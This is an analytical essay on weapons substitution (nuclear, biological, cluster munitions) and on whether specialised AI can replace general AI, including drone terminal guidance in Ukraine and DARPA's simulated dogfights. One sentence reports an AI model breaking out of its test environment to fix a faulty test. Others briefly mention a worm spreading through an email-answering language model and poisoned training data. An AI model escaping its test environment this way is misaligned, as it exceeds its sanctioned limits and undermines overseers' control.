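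The third premise was stronger in 1994 than it would have been a decade earlier. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich points out in *Forging a Path to a Post-Nuclear U.S. Military* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) that the US Eighth Air Force struck about 50 strategic targets in Germany during all of 1943, while coalition aircraft struck over three times as many on the first day of the Gulf War. That is roughly a thousandfold rise in the daily rate. But the comparison counts targets struck rather than targets destroyed, and the GAO's review later showed that those two numbers could differ widely. Nitze himself warned that television had made guided weapons look better than they were.

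He also limited his conclusion. He thought conventional weapons fell short of the threat from an arsenal like Russia's, and he wanted the United States to keep an "overwhelming" nuclear capability, whether or not it ever used it.

Five years later he dropped this reservation. In *A Threat Mostly To Ourselves*, Nitze (1999) called on the United States to get rid of its nuclear weapons unilaterally. He argued that using them would be unwise even in retaliation, because any nuclear strike would kill large numbers of innocent people. Conventional weapons could land within three feet of the aim point, he wrote, where the modern equivalent of a stick of dynamite would destroy anything on or near the surface. If a hostile state clearly intended to use nuclear weapons for its own gain, the United States could destroy those weapons first with conventional ones, and its intelligence services would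 give warning by reading the state's "mail".

The dynamite claim is too strong. By the cube-root rule, a weapon with a CEP of three feet needs about 12 kg of TNT to match the megaton warhead in the table, and a stick of dynamite weighs around 0.2 kg. A small bomb could carry 12 kg, so this error weakens the argument only slightly.

Pre-emption is a more serious difficulty because it has to be nearly perfect. Suppose an opponent has 20 warheads and the United States has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the United States has only a 36% chance of destroying all 20. In 1991 American planners did not know where most of Iraq's nuclear facilities were.

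Nitze also infers that, because nobody could wisely use nuclear weapons, owning them adds nothing to security. But a threat can deter even if carrying it out would be senseless, as long as the other side can't be sure it is empty. Nitze himself had relied on this in 1992. According to *No Retirement, 1989–2004*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he then thought the main purpose of American nuclear weapons was to deter other countries from using theirs, and he wanted a reserve as large as the arsenals of all the smaller nuclear powers combined.

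### Buried and mobile targets

Younger directed nuclear weapons work at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, so he had a professional interest in finding a continued need for the weapons. He nevertheless expected conventional weapons to take over some nuclear missions by about 2020. His paper sorts targets by what it would take to destroy them:

| Target | Precise conventional weapon | Nuclear weapon |
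|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile at a known position | Enough | Not needed |
| Mobile missile at an uncertain position | Likely to miss | May be needed, and may also fail if the error is many kilometres |
| Missile silo | Too little energy | About 5 kilotons on the door |
| Airfield or naval base | Only slowly, with a great deal of explosive | One large warhead or several smaller ones |
| Command post under hundreds of feet of rock | Cannot destroy it | High yield |
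| Facility under a mountain | Might cut its power or communications | May fail even at high yield |

Against mobile missiles, good intelligence replaces explosive power. If a nuclear warhead can wreck a missile launcher from 3 km away and a conventional weapon has to land within 10 m, the nuclear warhead covers the same area as 90,000 conventional weapons. This advantage disappears if reconnaissance can locate the launcher to within 10 m. Younger adds that steel netting, boulder fields or decoys could restore some of the nuclear warhead's advantage. He also notes that pilots in the 1999 Kosovo war hit the wrong place with precise weapons because their coordinates were inaccurate.

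Buried targets are harder to attack with conventional weapons, and an opponent can bury more of its sites. Krepinevich reported in 1997 that North Korea was already doing so. Conventional bombs have improved since then. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped twelve 30,000-pound penetrating bombs on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies under a mountain, though assessments of the damage differed. The attack shows that a conventional weapon can now threaten some sites that Younger placed out of reach. But only a large stealth bomber could deliver the bomb, and Iran could barely contest its own airspace.

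### Threatening destruction

Nuclear weapons also let a state threaten another with annihilation, and precise weapons are a poor substitute for that because they do so little unintended damage. Issues in Science and Technology's article favours deep cuts but calls nuclear weapons probably irreplaceable for this purpose. A state could try to make the same threat with ordinary bombs, but it would need a very large quantity of them. The bombs that the Allies took years to drop in the European theatre in the Second World War weighed, in total, only as much as the TNT equivalent of 27 warheads of 100 kilotons each.

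Nitze would have replied that a terrible threat is useless if nobody believes it. A simple calculation shows when he is right. Suppose nuclear retaliation would do an aggressor 1,000 units of damage and conventional retaliation 20. An aggressor planning to invade a small neighbour might put the chance of nuclear retaliation at 1% and of conventional retaliation at 90%. Its expected loss is then 10 from the nuclear threat and 18 from the conventional one, so the conventional threat deters better. If it were planning a nuclear attack on American cities, it might put the chance of nuclear retaliation at 50% or more. Its expected loss from the nuclear threat would then be at least 500, while its expected loss from the conventional threat could never exceed 20. The numbers are invented, but the argument does not depend on them. Conventional weapons can take over the deterrence of small wars without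 being able to deter a nuclear attack.

Replacing nuclear weapons with precise conventional ones can also push other states toward nuclear weapons. A country that cannot afford precise weapons, or expects to lose a conventional war, may see a nuclear arsenal as a cheap way to counter an opponent that has such weapons. Krepinevich observed in 1997 that Russia was already relying more on its nuclear forces as its conventional ones declined. Younger warned that advanced American conventional weapons could increase that reliance, and that Russian sensors might mistake a long-range conventional missile for a nuclear attack. In November 2024 Russia widened its stated conditions for nuclear use to include some large conventional air and missile attacks. The war in Ukraine had a lot to do with that change, so the change is only weak evidence for Younger's warning.

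Weaker states can also acquire precise weapons. Blair argues in *How to Defeat the United States* that American forces abroad depend on a few large air bases and ports, while a regional power can disperse and hide its forces at home. Precise conventional missiles might therefore do as much military damage to an American expedition as nuclear weapons would, and an American threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons would not be believable. On this view, precise conventional weapons can substitute for nuclear ones, but they do not favour the country that developed them.

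### The 1991 withdrawals and the arsenals of 2026

The largest American withdrawal of nuclear weapons came soon after the Gulf War. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (shorter-range weapons for use in battle) and most of its naval ones, and would put its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles into storage. In January 1992 he stopped production of several long-range systems.

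The collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, explains the decision to give up the tactical weapons better than guided bombs do. According to press reports that Valenzuela cites, the collapse removed roughly 3,000 potential targets from the American nuclear war plan. A shutdown at the only plant making the cores of American warheads had also created a shortage of cores. The timing might suggest that guided bombs had made the tactical weapons redundant, but nine months after the first announcement, Valenzuela was still asking what would carry out the weapons' missions, and whether anything needed to. If a substitute had caused the decision, planners would already have had an answer.

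Conventional strength probably made the withdrawal easier. The United States had just won a war without nuclear weapons, and it gave up nearly all its tactical ones. Russia, whose conventional forces were falling apart, made reciprocal promises but still had a very large tactical arsenal in 2000, by Younger's account. The two sides signed no treaty on these weapons and set up no system of inspection. The United States later retired the nuclear Tomahawk, but Congress has since funded a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines.

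Nine states still have nuclear weapons in 2026. They hold about 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and nearly nine-tenths belong to Russia and the United States. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Even advocates of conventional strike had expected a large nuclear force to remain. *The Transformation of Strategic-Strike Operations*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, proposed building the strategic force around precision weapons and electronic attack, with 2,000 to 3,000 nuclear warheads as the third element.

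### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare and ordered the disposal of the American stockpile. His order, the now declassified National Security Decision Memorandum 35, confined the biological programme to defensive research. Nuclear weapons were part of the reasoning. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president telling him that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so it did not need germs of its own as a deterrent.

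Nuclear weapons could replace biological ones for deterring a biological attack and for killing people on a vast scale. They did both more predictably, since germs act slowly and depend on the weather. Nuclear weapons could not replace the agents that the United States had developed to make enemy troops ill without killing most of them. Nixon gave these up as well, so having a substitute cannot fully explain his decision.

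Under the same memorandum, the United States kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. A nuclear threat could in principle have done this too. The United States seems to have kept chemical weapons but not biological ones because its commanders saw a battlefield use for nerve gas and little use for germs. Nixon also faced public anger over chemical and biological programmes, and the United States had an interest in discouraging biological weapons because they might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing.

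The Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal as a substitute, but it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Having the substitute was therefore not enough to make a state give up biological weapons. It made the decision easier for the United States, but politics and the weapons' low military value were much of the reason.

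### Cluster munitions

Armies use cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets, against spread-out targets such as troops and vehicles. Some of the bomblets fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In 2008 more than 100 states adopted a convention banning most of these weapons. The United States did not join, but it set a policy that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded.

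The US Army developed a partial substitute, a rocket warhead that sprays an area with tungsten fragments and leaves no bomblets behind. The fragments can kill troops and wreck trucks or radars, but they are less effective against armoured vehicles, which many of the older bomblets could pierce from above. The Army also had no comparable replacement ready for its large stock of cluster artillery shells. In November 2017 the Pentagon dropped the deadline and allowed commanders to keep the old munitions until it had enough better ones.

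In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send cluster shells to Ukraine, and further transfers followed. He said that Ukraine was running out of ammunition and that the United States was short of ordinary shells, so the older weapon was being used as a substitute for the conventional one. The Pentagon said that no more than 2.35% of the bomblets would fail to explode, which is above its own former limit. At that rate, a thousand shells with 88 bomblets each would leave about 2,000 unexploded.

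The prospect of a substitute did influence policy in this case. The United States set its deadline because it expected better munitions to arrive, and it kept the policy only as long as it still believed this. A state can retire the old weapon only once factories have made enough of the replacement for a long war, even if the replacement has already worked in a trial.

### Why some weapons bans succeed

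*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present. It concludes that a weapon's military value matters most to whether states want a ban, and that states weigh this value against how horrible the weapon seems. Whether a ban lasts depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply and check that others do, and how many states have to agree.

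A substitute makes a weapon easier to give up because it reduces the weapon's military value. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, finds that states resist banning a weapon if it is the only means of achieving some goal. The ban on blinding lasers is the best example of states giving up a weapon that had a substitute. The 1995 agreement prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows "dazzlers", which blind them for a short time. Armies could accept the ban because they kept most of the military effect.

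Other cases show that a ban can hold without an equally good substitute. Expanding bullets stop a person more reliably than ordinary ones, and police forces use them for that reason, yet armies have mostly obeyed an 1899 ban. Poison gas would also be useful in war, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks. Scharre and Lamberth attribute states' general restraint in using gas to the suffering it causes and to fear of retaliation in kind. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

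States are most willing to ban weapons that they do not value much, so it is hard to separate the effect of a substitute from that of low military value. The evidence also depends on what counts as a successful ban. Scharre and Lamberth count the cluster munitions ban as largely successful, but they also quote Crootof's remark that a ban is hard to call successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay outside it. Russia, Ukraine and the United States all stayed outside the cluster munitions ban. The record is clearer on how to write a rule, because states have kept to complete bans, such as "no gas", more often than to rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. But "no AI" would be much harder to define than "no gas".

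## Can a set of specialised systems do the work of a general one?

A state that wanted to do without general AI would need many specialised systems to do the jobs a general model could do. These systems can handle most tasks that people can describe in advance, but they do less well when a new task appears or when tasks are hard to separate. The best-known proposal for such a set of systems deals with new tasks by including a general ability to build more systems. Developers also now build many specialised systems from general models, so a state that uses those systems still depends on someone's general AI.

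### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) responds to writers who expected advanced AI to arrive as a single agent with its own goals. It proposes "comprehensive AI services" instead, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task with bounded resources and together cover everything a general agent could do. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions is a small example, since it combines separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and working out what the passenger means.

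A collection of thousands of services needs a way to send each task to the right one. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, and software sends a new task to the nearest service. He cites an algorithm that could already find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million points within milliseconds. If no service covers a task, another service trains a new system to do it. Training takes longer than using an existing service and requires data and computing power, but it allows the collection to keep growing.

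Drexler's proposal for Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is weak support for doing without general AI. He writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that his services need not be narrow. His disagreement with other writers is about how to organise general intelligence. A state that kept the specialised services but gave up the ability to develop new ones would have a much weaker system than the one he described.

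### Testing, control and cost

The clearest advantage of specialised systems is that they are easier to test. In a 2025 paper arguing for such systems, El-Mhamdi and colleagues borrow the software engineering practice of dividing a large system into modules, defining what each must do, and testing each one separately. Their example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does nothing else, researchers could study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex software now relies on it.

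Testing modules separately can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If a system has three modules that can each face 1,000 kinds of input, testing them separately takes 3,000 tests, while testing every combination takes a billion. But separate tests are enough only if the modules affect one another in ways the engineers have allowed for, and Drexler accepts that some combinations of stable components could behave unexpectedly. Engineers must also be able to define a correct output, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede is extremely hard for translation or for drafting an email.

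Specialisation also makes a system easier to control, because its owner can withhold access to whatever the task doesn't require. An image classifier doesn't need the internet, the file system or a webcam, so an attacker who takes it over gains little. This protection fails if other software acts on the system's output without checking it. For example, an attacker can spread a worm through a language model that answers emails automatically.

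General models may be easier to attack. Their developers train them on text from all over the web, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that malicious examples are harder to spot in such varied data. Models that accept longer inputs also let an attacker include more malicious content.

Drexler adds that separate systems can check one another's work. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.25%, but if they share all their blind spots, they still miss 5%. Two checkers made from the same general model are likely to share some blind spots, so the benefit depends on how their developers built them.

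The cost argument for specialised systems goes back to Adam Smith's pin factory, where dividing pin-making into eighteen operations greatly increased output. For AI, much of the saving is in running costs. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or part of a word it produces, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about a tenth of the computation of one with 70 billion. If the small model does a job equally well, using the large one is wasteful. Smith also saw that the size of the market limits specialisation. A rarely used system will not repay the cost of building and testing it.

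### Joining the parts

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, agrees that AI services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

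Ngo uses his own commentary as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. It's hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and pass the result to another that wrote about them. Ngo allows that an intelligent system can have parts, but he doubts that people can design the parts and their connections as well as training can. He notes that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming those divided by hand.

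Drexler answers that a single agent with the same abilities would need the same coordination between them, and that building it into one agent doesn't make it simpler. But the agent's developers may not have to design that coordination. Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model. Developers have since trained single models to translate, summarise and write code without designing the links between those skills. This weakens his reply considerably, although the companies that sell these models still surround them with separate tools and checks.

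The number of possible links also grows quickly as systems are added. If any two of 100 systems may need to exchange information, there are 4,950 possible pairs. A central coordinator reduces this to 100 connections, but it has to understand what the user wants and what every system can do. Ngo suspects that such a coordinator would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow long plans, so it would itself be a general system. Drexler would build the coordinator from narrower services too, but no test settles how well that would work.

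El-Mhamdi and colleagues report a similar finding from economics. If a company and its supplier find it hard to write down what the supplier must deliver, the company has a strong incentive to do the work itself.

### Skills that carry over, and tasks nobody listed

People use the same abilities for most of what they do, and Ngo argues that it would be wasteful to build those abilities again in every service. Statistics gives a precise version of this argument. Suppose an analyst has one noisy measurement xᵢ of each of k unknown quantities, and every measurement has a normally distributed error with variance σ². The obvious method is to take each measurement as it stands. If k is at least 3, however, the analyst can always lower the expected total squared error by multiplying every measurement by

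1 − (k − 2)σ² / (x₁² + … + xₖ²)

This result is known as Stein's paradox. With ten quantities and σ² = 1, the obvious method has an expected total error of 10. The correction lowers this to 2 if the true values are all zero but barely lowers it if they are far from zero, so pooling helps most when the quantities are alike.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this argument for generality very compelling, but reply that it leaves out the cost of computation and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. The guarantee in Stein's paradox also covers only the total error, so the error on any one quantity can rise. An air force that only wants to recognise radar signals therefore can't infer from the paradox that a model trained on everything will serve it better.

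New tasks are a more serious problem for specialised systems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues borrow the term "hypertelia" from biology, where it means the excessive growth of an organ, such as antlers too heavy for the deer. A tool that fits one setting too closely can likewise become useless in another. Kriuk, who is generally critical of large models, concedes that they are extremely good at handling tasks they were not explicitly trained for.

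Drexler proposes developing a new service when the need arises. This is reasonable if the user can wait and has suitable data. If neither is true, a general model can at least attempt the task immediately. A state could keep one general model for such cases and use specialised systems for everything else, but this would only reduce its use of general AI.

### Are tools pushed towards agency?

By one common definition, a tool calculates the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent calculates the action and carries it out. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour agents.

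One reason is speed. Amdahl's law implies that if a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can speed up the process by at most 1/h. Faster software can at most double the speed of a trading program that spends half its time waiting for human approval. The person's share also grows as the software improves. If a plan takes 167 hours of computing and one hour of human review, removing the reviewer saves 0.6% of the time. If better software cuts the computing to an hour, removing the reviewer saves half the time.

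People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other reason is that an agent can learn more from the same effort, because it can choose which data to study and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always act as one by only answering questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. That assumption is risky in war, where a single wrong action can be irreversible.

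*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AI systems to solve harder problems tends to make them more driven. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

Neither argument shows that agents have to be general, and Helsing's Centaur software is an example of a specialised agent. Gwern's argument matters for a set of specialised systems because a person often connects them. If competition removes that person, other software has to connect the systems, and it may have to be quite general to do this well.

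Drexler expects competition to give little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This seems plausible for decisions that already take weeks, but much less so for air defence. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow this handover. Drexler also sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks people will probably build AGI unless something actively prevents it.

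### How developers make specialised systems

One of the three main ways developers now make a specialised system is to train it from scratch, starting from random parameters and using only examples of the task. This works best when the data are plentiful and have a fixed form, as with radar signals or weather records. It also lets the developer choose a design that suits the problem. Kriuk observes that a very large language model remains a language model even when a simple decision tree would do the job better. However, a general model with the right tools can write the decision tree and run it.

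A second method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing general model further to produce a specialised one. This takes far fewer examples from the field, such as medical notes or legal contracts, than training a new model.

The third is distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher gives one possible next word a probability of 70% and another 20%. The student learns to reproduce both numbers, which tell it more than the single correct word would. In mathematical terms, training minimises

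−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. Developers can also simply train the student on text that the teacher has written. Drexler recommended distillation as a way to limit how much information a specialised system holds.

Somebody must build a general model before anyone can fine-tune it or distil specialised systems from it. These methods are attractive because many specialised systems can share the cost of that model. Suppose, using invented figures, that training a capable system for one job from scratch costs $20 million, while building a general model costs $1 billion and adapting it to each job costs another $1 million. Building and adapting the general model is cheaper if there are at least 53 jobs, since 1,000/(20 − 1) ≈ 52.6. If another country has already published the model's weights,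 adapting it is cheaper from the first job, but the user depends on that country to publish the next model.

### Comparisons from 2025

A 2025 report from the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much a small model can gain from training on a larger model's output. DeepSeek took an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger R1 model. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without examples from a larger model, it solved 47%. DeepSeek tested its own models and the competition had only 30 problems, but the difference between the two training methods is large. The small model came close to R1 mainly because DeepSeek had already built R1 and could use it to produce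 training examples.

OpenAI published a more direct comparison of specialised and general models in February 2025. It had trained its general model o1 further in programming and added a hand-designed procedure that generated thousands of candidate programs and chose which to submit. This raised the model's estimated rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 1,673 to 2,214. OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2,724 without that procedure. If the ratings work like chess ratings, the specialised system would beat the original o1 about 96% of the time and lose to o3 about 95% of the time.

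OpenAI also entered the specialised system in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points with 50 submissions allowed per problem. o3 later scored about 396 on the same problems under the same limit, above the gold medal threshold. OpenAI, which made both systems, ran the o3 test after the event. o3 was also a newer and more capable model, so the result is weak evidence about whether specialisation would have helped it too.

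Something similar happened in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems to solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of the company's general Gemini model solved five problems, working in ordinary language and within the time limit of four and a half hours. DeepMind had given this version extra mathematical training, so its success is evidence for combining general and specialised approaches.

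In chess, by contrast, specialised programs have been much stronger than general models. In August 2025 o3 won a tournament for general language models, and Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, put its strength at about 1,200 rating points, the level of a casual club player. The best chess programs are rated above 3,500. General models may have improved since then, but they don't need to close this gap if they can run a chess program, in which case the specialised program complements the general model.

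### How long a specialist's lead lasts

These comparisons date quickly because general models keep improving. Suppose that a specialist is s times as good as the best general model on some measure, that the specialist stays the same, and that general models double on the measure every D months. After t months general models have improved by a factor of 2^(t/D), so they catch up when 2^(t/D) = s. The lead lasts

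T = D × log₂(s)

months. An eightfold lead is three doublings, so it lasts 12 months if D is 4.

| Initial lead | Lasts, if D = 4 months | If D = 7 months | If D = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 8-fold | 12 months | 21 months | 36 months |
| 64-fold | 24 months | 42 months | 72 months |

Increasing a specialised system's lead from eightfold to 64-fold only doubles the time general models take to catch up. This is a problem for defence ministries, which buy slowly. If a ministry takes 18 months to build a system eight times as good as the general models available when the project began, and D is 4 months, general models catch up with it six months before it enters service.

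The measure has to be able to keep doubling, so it could be the length of task a system can complete but not a score out of 100. D also has to describe progress in the specialist's own field and under its own constraints. Models whose performance on programming tasks doubles every four months may improve far more slowly at steering a drone, especially if they have to run on the drone's own small computer.

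A specialist can also improve. If it doubles every E months, with E longer than D, its lead lasts log₂(s) / (1/D − 1/E) months. With s = 8, D = 4 and E = 12, the lead lasts 18 months, compared with 12 if the specialist does not improve. General models never catch up if the specialist doubles at least as fast as they do.

Rebuilding the specialist on each new general model is a simpler way to keep pace. If fine-tuning always makes a model eight times as good in its field, every new specialist starts from a better base and the lead lasts indefinitely, although delays reduce it. Suppose D is 4, each rebuild takes two months, and the developer releases a new specialist every six months, built from the best general model available when the rebuild began. The lead is then about 5.7-fold just after each release and falls to twofold just before the next.

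The benefit of fine-tuning may also shrink over time, because the makers of general models can add the same field to their training. If the benefit fell from eightfold to fourfold to twofold over three generations, there would soon be little reason to rebuild. A state can keep rebuilding only while it has access to new general models. Once it loses that access, its specialised model stays as it is and the original formula applies again.

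### The comparison with computer chips

Chip designers have faced a similar choice. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) models when designing a specialised processor makes more economic sense than waiting for general ones to improve. This depends on the fixed cost of the design, the number of chips over which the buyer can spread that cost, the gain in speed, and how quickly general processors are improving.

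The last of these has changed the answer. According to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending*, a specialised processor with a market of about 83,000 chips had to be 100 times as fast as a general-purpose one to be worthwhile in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast in 2008–2013.

The formula for a specialist's lead gives nearly the same result. General processors improved by about 48% a year in the earlier period, doubling every 1.8 years, and by 8% a year in the later one, doubling every 9 years. At the faster rate, a specialist with a hundredfold lead stays ahead for almost 12 years. At the slower rate, it needs a lead of only 2.5 times to stay ahead that long.

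General AI models have recently improved quickly, so the choice between specialised and general AI looks more like the choice between chips in the earlier period, when only a very large advantage could justify a specialised one. If progress in general models slowed sharply, specialised systems would become a much better investment.

Thompson and Spanuth also estimated that adapting software to a specialised processor costs $11 per line of code, or $11 million for a million-line program. Owners who have paid this are reluctant to switch back. An armed force that had built its databases, tests and training around specialised AI might be equally reluctant. Thompson and Spanuth expect applications that get no specialised chip, which they place in the "slow lane", to depend on general processors that are improving more and more slowly. A state without general AI would have no such fallback for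 tasks too rare to justify a specialised system.

The comparison is imperfect because a specialised chip can benefit from better manufacturing even if nobody designs a better general processor, whereas a fine-tuned model gains from its base only if somebody builds a better general model. Specialised chips have also made general AI more practical. Graphics processors were designed to draw images but proved well suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, and developers now use them and their successors to train the most general models.

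## Which combat tasks can specialised AI take over?

Specialised AI can already steer a small drone into its target after the pilot loses contact, and it has flown a fighter jet in mock combat. It can also search imagery for vehicles, though published figures from 2024 show that it did worse than soldiers, especially in snow. In all three tasks, people still decide what to attack. An opponent who studies such a system can often find a way to defeat it, so the system's usefulness depends heavily on how quickly its owner notices and responds.

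### A drone's last seconds of flight

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails near the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within about 200–300 m, and hills or buildings can also cut off a drone that flies low. Even when the link works, the signal may arrive two or three seconds late, and a truck moving at 40 km/h travels 33 m in three seconds.

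A terminal guidance module takes over the steering for this part of the flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a think tank report that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes how pilots use one common module, the VGI-9:

1. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal.
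2. If the signal fades, the pilot can switch on a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed zone.
3. The pilot finds a target in the video and locks the module onto it.
4. The module flies the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a similar module for about $50 to $100, including the camera and a small computer. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame, a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves, and another algorithm flies the drone.

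This is a simple task for a computer. If a target gets closer and its bearing doesn't change, the drone is on course to hit it. Homing missiles have long used a steering rule that follows from this, called proportional navigation:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration, V is the speed at which the weapon and the target approach each other, ω is the rate at which the line between them turns (in radians per second), and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If V is 25 m/s, N is 3 and the line turns by 2° per second, the drone must accelerate sideways at about 2.6 m/s². The rule does not depend on what the target is or why someone wants to hit it.

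CSIS reports that an autonomous navigation module raises the share of drones that hit their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, a unit would need 11 to 22 drones at the lower rates and two at the higher ones. CSIS also calls the change in hit rate a three- to fourfold improvement, which is right only for pilots who would otherwise hit about 20% of the time. Highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without help, so their gain is 1.4- to 2.7-fold. The module therefore replaces skill as well as the radio link, and soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day.

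These numbers come from interviews with people who make or use the drones, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled trial. They also include as successes drones that land within a "reasonable radius". The module will usually get a drone to a tank, but the drone may not hit the part where the armour is thin.

### From 2024 to 2026

Guidance modules were rare in 2024. In November, The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported that Ukraine had dozens of AI-assisted systems but used them in only a small part of its fleet. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was still sceptical about how far either side had got, but reported that Russian developers had started serial production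 of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen.

Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to an analyst's estimate in Breaking Defense (2025). The article called this "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which seems too high. If half of a fleet hits three or four times as often as before and the other half doesn't change, the whole fleet hits about two to two and a half times as often.

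By September 2026 these systems were much more common. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026) reports that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but gives no starting number. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), and the state's online marketplace for military technology lists 46 AI products.

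The defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed technology cluster, also ran the first large trial of guidance modules under a single set of rules. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each manufacturer had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven manufacturers passed.

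That standard was easy to meet. A drone that hits with probability p passes with probability p²(3 − 2p), so one that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. Six passes out of seven is roughly the expected result if every product hits 76% of the time, a rate that agrees well with CSIS's figures. But if every product hit only 50% of the time, six or more would still pass in about 6% of such trials. The published rules also don't mention jamming, smoke or decoys.

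People still carry out the rest of the mission. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls the current state "task-level autonomy", meaning autonomy in functions such as tracking and terminal guidance. Similarly, RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* reports that drones that intercept Shaheds now fly to the target by themselves once an operator has locked on.

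Long-range missions need far more human work. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he receives a 15- to 20-page plan for each attack, with details of air defences, satellite images and a minute-by-minute schedule. At the time, operators still flew most of the final approach by hand.

### Air combat

Air combat between two fighters is also a bounded task, but a much harder one. In 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams built AI agents to fly a simulated F-16. The teams relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives points for good results and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. The winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot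 in all five simulated fights.

The contest favoured the agent. The simulator gave it the exact position, speed and direction of its opponent at every moment, even when the opponent was behind it. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and had to keep the other aircraft in sight and judge its movements by eye. Small delays in that judgement matter a great deal. If an aircraft suddenly turns at nine times the acceleration of gravity and the pilot's estimate of its movement is half a second old, the aircraft is ½ × 88 × 0.5² = 11 m from where the pilot expects it to be, which is slightly more than the width of an F-16 (about 10 m).

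The rules also suited the agent. Both sides could use only guns, and the agent won many of its points by shooting head-on at close range. US Air Force training rules forbid such shots because the aircraft might collide, but a collision in a simulator can't kill anyone.

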